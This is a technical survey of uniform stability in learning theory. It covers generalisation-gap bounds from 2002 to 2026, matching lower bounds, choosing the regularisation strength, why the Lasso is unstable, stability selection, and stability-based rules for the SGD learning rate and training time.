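McDiarmid's inequality allows each term to fluctuate by about β√n as the other examples vary. If all n terms rose and fell together, their average would fluctuate just as much, and the 2002 proof does nothing to exclude this. But the terms are nearly uncorrelated. Write gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for gᵢ with zⱼ replaced by an independent copy. Then

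E gᵢgⱼ = E (gᵢ − gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)(gⱼ − gⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 4β².

The equality holds because multiplying out the brackets gives gᵢgⱼ and three other products, each of which averages to zero. In gᵢgⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, for example, gⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ does not depend on zᵢ, and gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ.

When the average of the n terms is squared, the squares contribute at most M²/n and the cross products at most 4β². The root-mean-square gap is therefore at most 2β + √(M²/n + 4β²), which is of order β + M/√n. Feldman and Vondrák first proved a result of this kind in 2018, bounding the mean-square gap by 16β² + 2M²/n. For n = 10,000, β = 0.01 and M = 1, their bound gives a root-mean-square gap of at most about 0.042. This settled how large the gap typically is, but not how large it can be on rare training sets.

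### Sharper bounds for rare training sets

To bound the gap on rare training sets, Feldman and Vondrák borrowed a technique from differential privacy. Suppose the gap exceeds t on 1% of training sets. Among 100 independent training sets, the largest gap then probably exceeds t, so a bound on the expected largest gap also limits t. To get that bound, they imagine, for the proof only, running the algorithm on all 100 sets and choosing a run with nearly the largest gap, using a randomised rule that is itself differentially private. The whole procedure, including the choice, is then stable, so a swap argument shows that the chosen run has a small expected gap. The resulting bound is of order √((βM + M²/n) log(1/δ)).

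Their 2019 paper reaches nearly the same bound more simply, by applying McDiarmid's inequality to less data. An average over n examples can be computed by averaging within blocks of n′ examples and then averaging the results. If we hold everything outside a block fixed, the 2002 argument gives a deviation of order β√n′ + M/√n′, which is smallest when n′ = M/β. For β = 0.01 and M = 1, blocks of 100 examples give 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while a single block of 10,000 gives 1 + 0.01 = 1.01.

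To do better, the 2019 proof also shrinks the range of the loss. At a fixed test point, the loss is itself a stable function of S, so it nearly always stays within about β√n of its average over training sets. Subtracting that average adds only ordinary sampling error. The proof then cuts off the rare values that remain far from zero, which leaves a function with a range of about β√n instead of M. With a smaller range, smaller blocks become worthwhile, and they in turn reduce the range further. For instance, cutting the block size by a factor of 4 halves the range. Repeating this over about log n rounds gives a bound of order

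β log n · log(n/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n).

The difficult part is cutting off values without making the algorithm less stable or shifting its average gap.

Bousquet and colleagues avoided the cutting off. They grouped the examples into nested blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more, and averaged out each gᵢ's dependence on the other examples in its block, one block size at a time. At block size k, this changes each term by about β√k. The k changes within a block are independent once the examples outside it are fixed, so they add up to about √k · β√k = kβ. There are n/k blocks, so the total is about nβ for every block size, or β after dividing by n. The block size doubles about log n times (14 times for 10,000 examples), so the stability term becomes β log n · log(1/δ).

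In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the remaining log n. They pair each example with an independent copy and toss a coin to decide which of the two to use. Once the pairs are fixed, only the n coin tosses are random. Controlling rare large gaps then comes down to bounding the average of a product of n factors, each close to 1. They show that this average equals the expected number of fixed points of a certain random map, which sends each sequence of n tosses to another such sequence. Given one fixed point, the expected number of others is below 2, and it follows that the expected total stays below a constant that does not depend on n. The proof covers all block sizes at once, so there are no levels to add up. The bound is of order

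β log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n).

The table compares the bounds for n = 10,000, β = 0.01, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, using natural logarithms. The third column drops all numerical constants, and the last uses the constants in the proofs.

| Source | Order of the bound (M = 1) | Constants dropped | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β√(n log(1/δ)) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 2.2 | 3.1 |
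| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √((β + 1/n) log(1/δ)) | 0.22 | 2.9 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β log n · log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 1.3 | not specified |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | β log n · log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.45 | about 60 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.07 | 6.0 |

The stability term accounts for 2.1 of the 2.2 in the first row. Both 2019 bounds are worse here than the 2018 bound, even with constants dropped, because ln n is 9.2. Adding data while β stays at 0.01 widens the difference, because ln n grows. A smaller β can reverse the order. With β = 0.001, the bound of Bousquet and colleagues is 0.064 and the 2018 bound is 0.071.

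The third column shows how the bounds scale, but it is not a guarantee. Every figure in the last column is above 1, so none of these theorems guarantees anything in this case. But the older mean-square bound, combined with Chebyshev's inequality, limits the gap to 0.42 with 99% probability.

The new bound helps when there is more data. With a million examples and β = 0.001, the 2002 bound is 3.0, the 2018 bound is 0.93 and the 2026 bound is 0.60, constants included. The mean-square bound is much smaller, at 0.042. For a very stable algorithm, the 2002 bound is still the best of the four high-probability bounds with explicit constants. With 10,000 examples and β = 2/n, it is 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the 2026 bound, 0.46 for the 2018 bound and about 1.4 for the bound of Bousquet and colleagues. So the later papers are more useful for understanding how the gap depends on β than for certifying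 a particular model.

### The matching lower bound

*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) limits how far these bounds can still improve. It constructs an algorithm whose gap is at least β/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. In essence, every example belongs to one of a huge number of categories and carries a random sign. The algorithm remembers the sign it saw in each category and moves its prediction slightly in that direction. This lowers the loss on the training examples but not on new ones, whose signs are random, so it produces a gap proportional to β. The M/(32√n) term is ordinary sampling error, since a training set can by chance contain too few examples from the categories with larger losses.

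This result left open whether the factor log(1/δ) next to β is necessary. Bousquet and colleagues had found functions gᵢ that require it, but their values grow with n, so these functions can't come from an algorithm with a bounded loss.

The natural way to turn their example into an algorithm fails. Let T be the sum of n random signs in the training data, and let the algorithm make predictions of size βT. The gap is then about βT²/n. On the fraction e^(−p) of training sets with the largest T, T is about √(np), so the gap is about βp, the size we want. But the predictions have size β√(np), which exceeds the allowed maximum M exactly when βp exceeds the sampling error M√(p/n). Clipping the predictions to the allowed range therefore removes the effect when it would exceed the sampling error.

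Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, solved this by using an enormous number of random features. A feature affects the predictions only if its signs in the training data are extremely lopsided, and at any input the predictor uses only the largest positive and negative contributions, so its output stays bounded. A single such algorithm has a gap of at least a constant times

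min{M, β log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n)}

with probability at least δ, for every δ from 1/e down to about e^(−cn), where c is a small constant. Together with the August upper bound, this determines the worst possible gap up to a constant factor.

The algorithm shows that a proof using only β and M can't give a better bound, so a sharper guarantee for a particular method has to use some other property of that method. The algorithm is highly artificial, needing more than 10¹³⁰ features for 10,000 examples, and it does not show that ridge regression or any other practical method has gaps this large.

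### Is stability necessary?

A small gap does not make a predictor good, but a stable algorithm that also fits its training data well does have low risk. Let f* be the best predictor in the class under consideration. It does not depend on S, so its expected empirical risk equals its risk, and

E R(A(S)) − R(f*) = E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] + E[R_S(A(S)) − R_S(f*)].

The first term on the right is the expected gap, which is at most β. The second is at most the amount by which A's empirical risk exceeds the lowest possible value. If both shrink to zero as n grows, so does the expected excess risk. A problem is learnable if some algorithm achieves this at a rate that holds for every distribution.

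Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002) proved a converse for yes-or-no classification. A class of classifiers is learnable exactly when empirical risk minimisation (ERM) over it is stable in a weak sense. The condition, as stated in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (Villa, Rosasco and Poggio, 2013), is that deleting an example changes the loss at that example very little, for all but a small fraction of training sets.

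This condition is necessary because, under ERM, deleting an example can never lower the loss on it. The predictor trained without zᵢ already minimises the total loss on the other examples. If it also had a lower loss at zᵢ than the predictor trained on S, its total loss on S would be below the minimum, which is impossible. The change in loss is therefore never negative, so its average size is the expected risk with n − 1 examples minus the expected empirical risk with n. Uniform convergence holds for every learnable class of classifiers, so both quantities approach the lowest risk in the class as n grows, and their difference tends to zero.

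This result conflicts with Bousquet and Elisseeff's remark that an algorithm must depart significantly from ERM to be stable. They meant uniform stability, but the remark is too strong even for that, because the mean minimises the empirical squared error and has uniform stability 2/n.

Outside classification, ERM can fail on problems that other algorithms learn. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the algorithm must choose a vector w with infinitely many coordinates and length at most 1. Each training example is a sequence of fair coin tosses, one for each coordinate. The loss is the length of w after setting to zero every coordinate whose toss was tails. This loss is convex, and the zero vector has loss 0 on every example.

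For any n, there are coordinates whose toss was tails in all n examples. The vector with a 1 in such a coordinate and 0 everywhere else has empirical risk 0, but its risk is 1/2, because the next toss is heads half the time. The largest gap between risk and empirical risk over all vectors is therefore at least 1/2 for every n, so uniform convergence fails.

ERM might still choose the zero vector. Adding the small term 0.01 Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ(wₖ − 1)² to the loss prevents this by slightly favouring positive coordinates. A unique vector now has the lowest empirical risk. Increasing a coordinate that was always tails reduces the added term without changing the rest of the training loss, so this vector must have length 1. Every vector of length 1 has a risk of at least 1/2, while the zero vector has a risk of 0.01, and more data never corrects the mistake. But adding a penalty λ‖w‖², with λ shrinking slowly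 as n grows, makes the algorithm uniformly stable, and it then learns the problem.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that in this wider setting too, a problem with bounded loss is learnable exactly when some stable algorithm nearly minimises the empirical risk. An algorithm is stable in this sense if, for every training set and test point, replacing one training example changes the loss very little, averaged over which example is replaced.

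Subsampling shows why a learnable problem must have such an algorithm. Suppose algorithm B learns the problem, and A runs B on just 100 of a million training examples. Replacing any of the other 999,900 has no effect, so the average change is at most 0.0001M. A also comes close to the lowest empirical risk if 100 examples are enough for B to learn well. This is because B works for every distribution, including the one that picks examples at random from the training set S, and the risk under that distribution is the empirical risk on S. A's subsample is nearly the same as 100 independent draws from that distribution, since such draws rarely include a repeat. As n grows, the subsample must grow too, but more slowly than √n.

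This proves that a stable learner exists, but not that it is worth using, since A ignores almost all of its data. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* describes a procedure that succeeds on every learnable problem, but warns that such generic algorithms usually need far too much computation to be practical.

The theorem also does not imply that every good algorithm is uniformly stable. Algorithm A is not, because changing one of its 100 training examples may change the predictor completely. In classification with the 0-1 loss, no algorithm that learns anything from its data is uniformly stable.

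A good algorithm can even be made unstable without changing its risk. One way is to add the memoriser's table of stored labels and leave all other predictions unchanged. If inputs never repeat, the risk stays the same, but the empirical risk falls to 0. When some labels are random errors, the gap between the two does not shrink to 0 however large n is, so even average replace-one stability fails.

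One-nearest-neighbour rules and many large neural networks fit their training labels perfectly. Their training error is zero, so the gap between risk and training error equals the risk, and no theorem can show that it is small when labels are noisy. Bousquet and colleagues suggest comparing the risk with the leave-one-out error instead, using a definition of stability that excludes test points that appear in the training set. They add that proving useful stability results of this kind for realistic algorithms would take more work.

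## Choosing the strength of regularisation

Regularised ERM returns the predictor f that minimises

R_S(f) + λ‖f‖²,

the average training loss plus a penalty on the size of f. For a wide class of losses, uniform stability has a simple upper bound in terms of λ and n. Because the expected generalisation gap is at most β, that bound leads to a recommended value for λ.

### Why the penalty makes learning stable

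For a linear predictor with weights w, the size ‖f‖ is the length of w. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It extends the method to curved predictors, built as weighted sums of similarities to particular inputs, and gives each of them a size ‖f‖. The proof needs only one fact about kernels, which is that a small predictor has small outputs everywhere:

|f(x)| ≤ κ‖f‖,

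where κ² is an upper bound on k(x, x). For linear predictors, κ is the length of the longest possible input. The loss must also be convex in the prediction and have slope at most σ, so that changing a prediction by r changes the loss by at most σr. (In this section σ is a slope, not a standard deviation.)

Let F be the objective above, and let F′ be the same objective without the i-th example's loss, still divided by n. Let f minimise F and f′ minimise F′. The penalty curves upwards at the same rate everywhere, so moving away from the minimiser always has a cost: for every predictor g,

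F(g) ≥ F(f) + λ‖g − f‖².

In the language of optimisation, F is strongly convex with μ = 2λ. The same inequality holds for F′ and f′. Take g = f′ in the inequality for F and g = f in the one for F′, and add them. Everything cancels except the loss on the missing example:

2λ‖f − f′‖² ≤ (1/n) [ℓ(f′, zᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)] ≤ (σκ/n) ‖f − f′‖.

So ‖f − f′‖ is at most σκ/(2λn). Moving the predictor by that distance changes the loss at any test point by at most σκ times as much, which gives removal stability

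β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved this in 2002. Replacement stability is at most twice as large, σ²κ²/(λn). (Strictly, f′ is what the algorithm returns on n − 1 examples with a very slightly larger λ. This doesn't affect the replacement bound, because both neighbouring datasets lead to the same f′.) The bounds don't depend on the number of features, so the result also covers kernels that correspond to infinitely many features.

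Other penalties also work if they have enough curvature. Bousquet and Elisseeff studied an algorithm that spreads weights over a family of predictors, with a penalty of λ times the relative entropy of the weights with respect to a fixed starting distribution. Its removal stability is at most M²/(λn).

### Support vector machines and ridge regression

A support vector machine for classification uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), whose slope is at most 1. Deleting one training example therefore changes the machine's output at any input by at most κ²/(2λn). The regression version uses a loss that is zero for errors smaller than ε and rises with slope 1 beyond that, so the same bound applies. With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.005.

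Practical support vector machines usually add a constant b to the output without penalising it. Bousquet and Elisseeff left b out and asked whether their result would still hold with it. It does not hold for uniform stability in regression. If every training input is zero and ε = 0, only b affects the fit, and the best b is the median label, which can jump from 0 to 1 when one label changes.

Ridge regression uses the squared error, whose slope grows with the error. For labels between 0 and B, Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded the slope by σ = 2B and obtained β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn). This is valid only if predictions also stay between 0 and B, which ridge regression doesn't guarantee. For example, if every training input is 0.1, every label is 1, and λ = 0.01, it gives the input a weight of 5 and predicts 5 for an input of 1. We can find a valid bound on the slope by comparing the solution with the zero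 predictor, whose objective is at most B². The solution's penalty can't exceed B², so its outputs are at most κB/√λ in size, and σ = 2B(1 + κ/√λ) is enough. With B = κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this raises the bound on β from 0.02 to 2.4. For small λ, the bound for ridge regression therefore grows as 1/λ² instead of 1/λ, unless something else keeps the predictions in range.

### From stability to a value of λ

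Let f* be any fixed predictor that we would be content to match. As before, the expected excess risk over f* is the expected gap plus the expected difference in empirical risk between A(S) and f*. The gap is at most σ²κ²/(λn). The other part is at most λ‖f*‖², because A(S) minimises the regularised objective and so

R_S(A(S)) + λ‖A(S)‖² ≤ R_S(f*) + λ‖f*‖².

Together,

E R(A(S)) − R(f*) ≤ λ‖f*‖² + σ²κ²/(λn).

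Increasing λ raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

λ = σκ/(‖f*‖√n),

where the bound is 2σκ‖f*‖/√n. If σ, κ and ‖f*‖ are all 1 and n = 10,000, this gives λ = 0.01 and an expected excess risk of at most 0.02.

Under this rule, λ should halve whenever the number of training examples quadruples. Software for support vector machines often fixes the penalty at ½‖f‖² and multiplies the summed loss by a constant C. In that form C = 1/(2λn), so C should also halve.

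The rule can't give a value for λ, because ‖f*‖ is unknown. Setting λ wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction raises the bound by only 25%, but a factor of 10 multiplies it by about 5. A guess at ‖f*‖ can easily be off by a factor of 10. If a good predictor needs a norm of 10 and the user assumes 1, the bound rises from 0.2 to about 1.

The bound also ignores how noisy the labels are, and it may be far from the true risk. The one-number predictor c = ȳ/(1 + λ) shows both problems. If the labels have mean θ and variance v, its expected excess risk over the best constant is

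(λ²θ² + v/n)/(1 + λ)²,

which is smallest at λ = v/(nθ²). The best λ is thus proportional to the noise and falls as 1/n, not 1/√n. With 10,000 labels from fair coin flips, it is 0.0001. The rule gives 0.04, since σ = 2 and ‖f*‖ = 0.5. Regularising 400 times too strongly makes the excess risk about 16 times larger than necessary, 0.00039 instead of 0.000025, though both are far below the guaranteed 0.02. The proof counts only the curvature of the penalty. Here the squared error has plenty of its own, so the mean is stable even with λ = 0, where the formula for β is infinite.

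So the rule is better for setting the scale of a search than for choosing the final value of λ. Someone who has tuned λ on a small sample can use the rule to guess which values to try on a larger one, and then compare a few of them by leave-one-out or validation error.

For regularised algorithms, Bousquet and Elisseeff's high-probability bound on the gap is of order 1/(λ√n). As they pointed out, it is informative only if λ is much larger than 1/√n, but the rule chooses a λ of exactly that order. For a support vector machine with κ = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.046 at λ = 1 and 0.32 at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.01 it is 3.1, the same useless value found earlier for β = 0.01. Bousquet and Elisseeff guessed that a bound of order 1/√(λn) should be possible, and Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 bound has this form. The sharpest later bound is informative as long as λ is much larger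 than 1/n, and at the rule's λ it is of order 1/√n, like the bound on the expected excess risk.

### Why the Lasso is unstable

The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, λ Σ|wⱼ|, instead of on the squared length of w. It sets many weights to exactly zero, so people use it to select variables. But the penalty has no curvature in directions that shift weight between features whose weights have the same sign, so the stability proof fails.

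*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows that the Lasso is unstable, using a dataset in which every feature appears twice. The Lasso can put its weights on either copy with the same fit and the same penalty. One extra example has label 0 and features that are zero in the first copy but not in the second. Putting all the weights on the first copy predicts this example perfectly. If it is deleted, putting them all on the second copy is equally good. However much data there is, the loss on the deleted example can then be as large as any loss the Lasso could have on an example with label 0, given half as many features.

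The argument relies on an unlucky choice between two equally good solutions, but the Lasso can still be unstable when a small change to the data removes the tie. Take 99 examples with features (1, 1.0001) and label 1, one example with features (0, 1) and label 0, and λ = 0.1. The Lasso puts a weight of about 0.95 on the first feature and almost none on the second. Without the last example, it puts all the weight on the second feature, which is slightly larger and so needs less weight. The prediction for the input (0, 1) jumps from about 0 to 0.95. Ridge regression with the same λ divides the weight almost evenly in both cases, and its prediction moves by only 0.024. With 10,000 examples, the ridge prediction moves about a hundred times less, while the Lasso's still jumps by 0.95 if the two features are close enough to equal.

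The Lasso predicts about 0.95 for an input like the other 99, whether or not the last example is in the training set. Its instability therefore does little harm to predictions unless the two features stop moving together in new data. The instability also matters when someone reads the selected variables as an explanation.

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) generalised the result and concluded that sparsity and stability are fundamentally at odds. This is too broad if "sparse" just means having many zero weights. The elastic net adds a squared penalty λ₂‖w‖² to the Lasso's penalty and still produces zero weights. If the slope of the loss is bounded, the proof at the start of this section applies to the elastic net with λ₂ in place of λ, because adding another convex penalty does not reduce the curvature. The instability comes from discarding one of two interchangeable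 features, whereas the elastic net divides the weight between them.

### Choosing λ by the stability of the selected variables

A λ that predicts well may select too many variables when the aim is to find the relevant ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010) demonstrated this in *Stability selection* on 115 samples of a bacterium, with vitamin production as the response and the activity of 4,088 genes as the features. They kept six genes associated with the response and shuffled the values of all the others across samples, which turned those genes into noise. The Lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 of the noise genes.

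Stability selection draws many random subsamples of half the data, runs the Lasso on each, and records how often it selects each variable. It keeps a variable if this frequency reaches a cut-off π at some penalty strength λ in a chosen range. In an example with six real genes among noise variables, at least four of the six stood out from the noise, compared with three for the ordinary Lasso. All six stood out when the method also randomised the penalties of individual variables.

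If π is above 1/2, the expected number of noise variables that the method keeps is at most

q²/((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of variables and q is the average number that the Lasso selects on a subsample at one or more values of λ in the range. This turns the choice of λ into a choice of how many mistakes to tolerate. With 4,088 genes and π = 0.9, allowing one expected mistake means limiting the range of λ so that q is at most 57. The proof assumes that the Lasso does no worse than random guessing and treats all noise variables alike, in the sense that exchanging them would not change the probabilities of selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that the second assumption is stronger than one would wish. It is doubtful when some noise variables are strongly correlated with relevant ones and others are not.

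If two variables are nearly identical, the Lasso picks one on some subsamples and the other on the rest, so both may fall below the cut-off. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, address this by giving each variable its own penalty. They rank the variables by a form of ridge regression that takes correlations into account, then multiply the penalty on the variable with rank r by 1 − 1/r. The top variable has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90% of it.

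To choose λ, they run this Lasso on 100 half-size subsamples at each candidate value and score how consistent the selections are. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average variance of the yes-or-no selections to the variance that would result if every variable were equally likely to be selected. It is 1 if the same variables are selected every time and about 0 if the selection is random. They use the smallest λ with a score of at least 0.75 or, if no λ reaches 0.75, the smallest whose score is within one standard deviation of the best. Choosing the smallest λ takes accuracy into account, because once the selection is consistent enough, further shrinkage would tend to reduce predictive accuracy.

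The simulations used 100 examples and 1,000 variables. Only five variables were relevant, and each was strongly correlated with 199 others. The median score was 0.75, and the ordinary Lasso had the lowest median of the methods compared. The new method also identified the relevant variables more accurately than the Lasso at every cut-off. On data from 60 mice with 22,575 gene measurements, the Lasso's highest score at any λ was 0.054, compared with 0.85 for the new method, which selected two genes that earlier studies had also reported.

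The 0.85 overstates the stability of the whole procedure. Nouraie and colleagues compute the ranking once, from all the data, and use it for every subsample, so the score does not reflect how the ranking would change with different data. Since the top variable has no penalty, the Lasso selects it practically every time, whether or not it is relevant. If one other variable entered at random each time, the score would still be about 0.5. A λ large enough to exclude every variable except the top one brings the score to 1. Passing the 0.75 threshold is therefore weak evidence that the selected variables are the right ones. In the main simulation comparison, a Lasso with penalties based on an initial Lasso fit had the highest stability and very poor accuracy. Nouraie and colleagues also warn that stability alone is insufficient.

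### What extra stability costs

Bousquet and Elisseeff ended their paper by suggesting that people design algorithms to be as stable as possible. Taken literally, this leads to an algorithm that ignores its data. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) instead treat stability as a constraint. They ask how accurate an estimator can be if replacing one example can move its estimate by at most α, a condition called argument stability earlier. They measure accuracy by the worst-case mean squared error over a class of distributions.

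The lower bound on the error comes from comparing two datasets that call for different answers. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of n values between −r and r, and replacing one value moves the estimate by at most α. The estimate should be −r if all the values are −r, and r if they are all r. Changing one dataset into the other takes n replacements, so the estimate moves by at most nα, although it should move by 2r. The error is therefore at least r − nα/2 on at least one of the two datasets. For general problems, the proof pairs random datasets from two distributions so that the datasets differ in as few examples as possible.

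For the bounded mean, they showed that when α is at most 2r/n, the smallest achievable worst-case error is exactly the larger of (r − nα/2)² and r²/(√n + 1)². The earlier predictor ȳ/(1 + λ), which shrinks the sample mean towards zero, achieves this error. The table shows the predictor's performance for r = 1 and n = 10,000.

| λ | Stability α | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000200 | 0.000100 |
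| 0.01 | 0.000198 | 0.000098 |
| 0.1 | 0.000182 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.000100 | 0.25 |

The best value is λ = 1/√n = 0.01, which matches the scaling of the earlier rule. For a particular distribution, a different λ may be better, as the coin flips showed. Increasing λ up to 0.01 slightly improves accuracy but makes the estimate only 1% more stable. Beyond that, making the estimate another 8% more stable multiplies the error by about 84. Halving the influence of each example leaves an error of 0.25, compared with 1 for always guessing zero.

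The accuracy lost to a stability constraint also depends on whether the constraint applies to every replacement (uniform stability) or only on average. Chakraborty and colleagues define average-case stability by taking the worst dataset but averaging over which of its examples change. For bounded data, both constraints start to reduce accuracy at about the same level, of order r/n. They differ sharply when the data are unbounded and only their mean square is limited, to at most r². A single extreme value can then move the sample mean by any amount, so a uniformly stable estimator has to discard values larger than about nα/2. To keep the usual error of order r²/n, it needs an α of order r/√n, which for 10,000 examples is about 100 times looser than r/n. Under average-case stability, the usual error is still achievable with α of order r/n. A user who needs protection only against typical changes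 would therefore lose a lot of accuracy by insisting on uniform stability with such data.

The results of Chakraborty and colleagues also qualify the supposed conflict between sparsity and stability. The task is to estimate a mean vector with d coordinates, at most s of them nonzero. The standard method, soft-thresholding, moves every coordinate of the sample mean towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Its worst-case stability is 2r√d/n. Chakraborty and colleagues instead move each coordinate by the size of the (s + 1)-th largest, so that at most s remain nonzero. A coordinate then enters or leaves the selection with a value near zero, so the estimate does not jump. With a small extra shrinkage if needed, this estimator has stability 4√2·r√s/n for any d, and its error is still of the best possible order. With d = 10,000 and s = 25, its stability is about 28r/n, compared with 200r/n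 for soft-thresholding. However, the user has to know s in advance.

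## Choosing the learning rate and training time in convex problems

The stability bounds for regularised methods assume that training finds the exact minimiser. Most training instead uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes T steps and stops wherever it is. Each step picks a random training example z and moves the parameter vector w against the gradient of the loss on it:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w, z).

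In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) bounded the stability of SGD in terms of the learning rate η and the number of steps T. For many convex losses, the bound depends on η and T only through their product, ηT.

### Conditions on the loss

Fix one example and treat the loss on it as a function of w.

- It is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.
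- It is L-Lipschitz if moving w by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. Its gradient then has length at most L.
- It is H-smooth if moving w by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Hr. This rules out kinks.
- It is μ-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as fast as the parabola (μ/2)‖w‖².

For a linear classifier with inputs of length at most 1, the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)) is convex with L = 1 and H = 1/4. The hinge loss is convex with L = 1, but its kink means it is not smooth. The squared error is convex and smooth, but it is Lipschitz only if the predictions stay bounded. None of these losses is strongly convex when w has several coordinates, but adding the penalty λ‖w‖² gives μ = 2λ, as before.

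### Two runs with the same random choices

Suppose two neighbouring datasets differ only in their i-th example, and SGD runs on both from the same starting point, picking the same position in each dataset at every step. Let δ be the distance between the two runs' parameter vectors, w and w′, so δ starts at 0.

With probability 1 − 1/n, a step picks a position other than i, so both runs use the same example. Their gradients can still differ, because w and w′ do. Write v for w − w′ and g for the difference between the gradients. After the step, the squared distance is

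‖v − ηg‖² = ‖v‖² − 2η g·v + η²‖g‖².

For a convex, H-smooth loss, g·v is at least ‖g‖²/H, so the new squared distance is at most ‖v‖² − η(2/H − η)‖g‖². When η ≤ 2/H, this is no larger than ‖v‖², so a step on a shared example never pushes the runs apart. The limit is tight for the parabola Hw²/2, where a step multiplies w by 1 − ηH and two runs move apart once η exceeds 2/H.

With probability 1/n, the step samples position i and the two runs use different examples. Each run moves by at most ηL, so δ grows by at most 2ηL.

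On average, then, δ grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. Adding up the steps, and multiplying by L to turn a distance into a change in loss, gives

β ≤ (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ,

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. With a constant learning rate this is 2L²ηT/n. Here β limits the change in expected loss, averaged over SGD's random choices. If SGD instead goes through the data in shuffled order, it uses the i-th example exactly once per pass, and the same bound holds after any number of whole passes.

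The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and it holds without a penalty term in the loss. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, one pass gives β ≤ 0.02. The bound is exact for some losses. If the loss is Lzw for a single parameter w and examples z = ±1, replacing a 1 with a −1 moves the two runs apart by exactly 2ηL each time they use that example, and the other steps leave the distance between them unchanged.

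For a μ-strongly convex loss and η ≤ 1/H, a step on a shared example brings the runs closer, multiplying δ by at most 1 − ημ. The expected distance after a step is then at most (1 − ημ) times the previous one, plus 2ηL/n. Shrinkage and growth balance at 2L/(μn), and a distance that starts at 0 never exceeds this level on average. Hence

β ≤ 2L²/(μn).

The slope of a strongly convex function grows without limit, so no finite L bounds it everywhere. Hardt and colleagues move w back to the nearest point of a bounded region after each step and take L to be the steepest slope inside that region. Moving w back never increases the distance between two runs. Neither η nor T appears in this bound. A larger learning rate pushes the runs further apart on the i-th example but pulls them together faster on all the others. Stability is therefore no reason to stop training early when the loss is strongly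 convex.

### A formula for the learning rate

Without strong convexity, β grows with ηT, while a small ηT leaves the empirical risk far from its minimum. Let D be the distance from the starting point to a minimiser of the empirical risk. A classical result of Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin concerns the average of the T parameter vectors that SGD passes through. Its expected empirical risk exceeds the minimum by at most

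D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

The first term is large if the steps are too few or too small to cover the distance D. The second comes from the noise in following the gradient of one example at a time.

Averaging also halves the stability bound, to L²ηT/n, because the runs are on average only about half as far apart during training as at the end. Adding this to the optimisation error bounds the expected excess risk over the best w:

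D²/(2ηT) + (ηL²/2)(1 + 2T/n).

The sum is smallest at

η = D√n / (L√(T(n + 2T))),

where it equals (DL/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T). The table gives the values for L = D = 1 and n = 10,000.

| Passes over the data | η | ηT | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0058 | 58 | 0.0173 |
| 10 | 0.00069 | 69 | 0.0145 |
| 100 | 0.000071 | 71 | 0.0142 |

Going from one pass to ten lowers the bound by 16%, and going from ten to a hundred lowers it by another 2%. But an older argument gives a better bound for a single pass. As long as every example is new when SGD uses it, each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the risk itself, so Nemirovski and Yudin's result applies directly to the risk. With η = D/(L√n) = 0.01, the excess risk after one pass is at most DL/√n = 0.01, which is below every value in the table. This argument fails as soon as an example comes up again. The stability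 bound therefore guarantees that further passes do limited harm, but it does not show that they help. (It does have one advantage that the table leaves out. It starts from the lowest empirical risk, which can be well below the risk of the best w.)

As with λ, the formula is better for scaling a known learning rate than for choosing one from scratch, because D is unknown and L is a worst-case value. For a fixed number of passes, η should halve when the dataset quadruples. For a fixed dataset and more than a few passes, η should roughly halve when the number of passes doubles.

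### Early stopping and small steps

The last column of the table hardly changes because ηT hardly changes. The stability and distance terms depend only on ηT, so halving the learning rate and doubling the training time doesn't change them. If the learning rate is fixed at 0.001, the bound reaches its minimum of 0.0146 after about 71,000 steps, or seven passes. Continuing to 100 passes raises it to 0.10. Using a smaller learning rate can reduce the bound at 100 passes to 0.0142.

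Learning rate and training time are only partial substitutes, because the jitter term ηL²/2 depends on η but not on the number of steps. Early stopping therefore can't make up for a learning rate that is much too high. With η = 0.1, the best stopping point is after about 700 steps, but the bound there is still 0.064, of which jitter accounts for 0.05.

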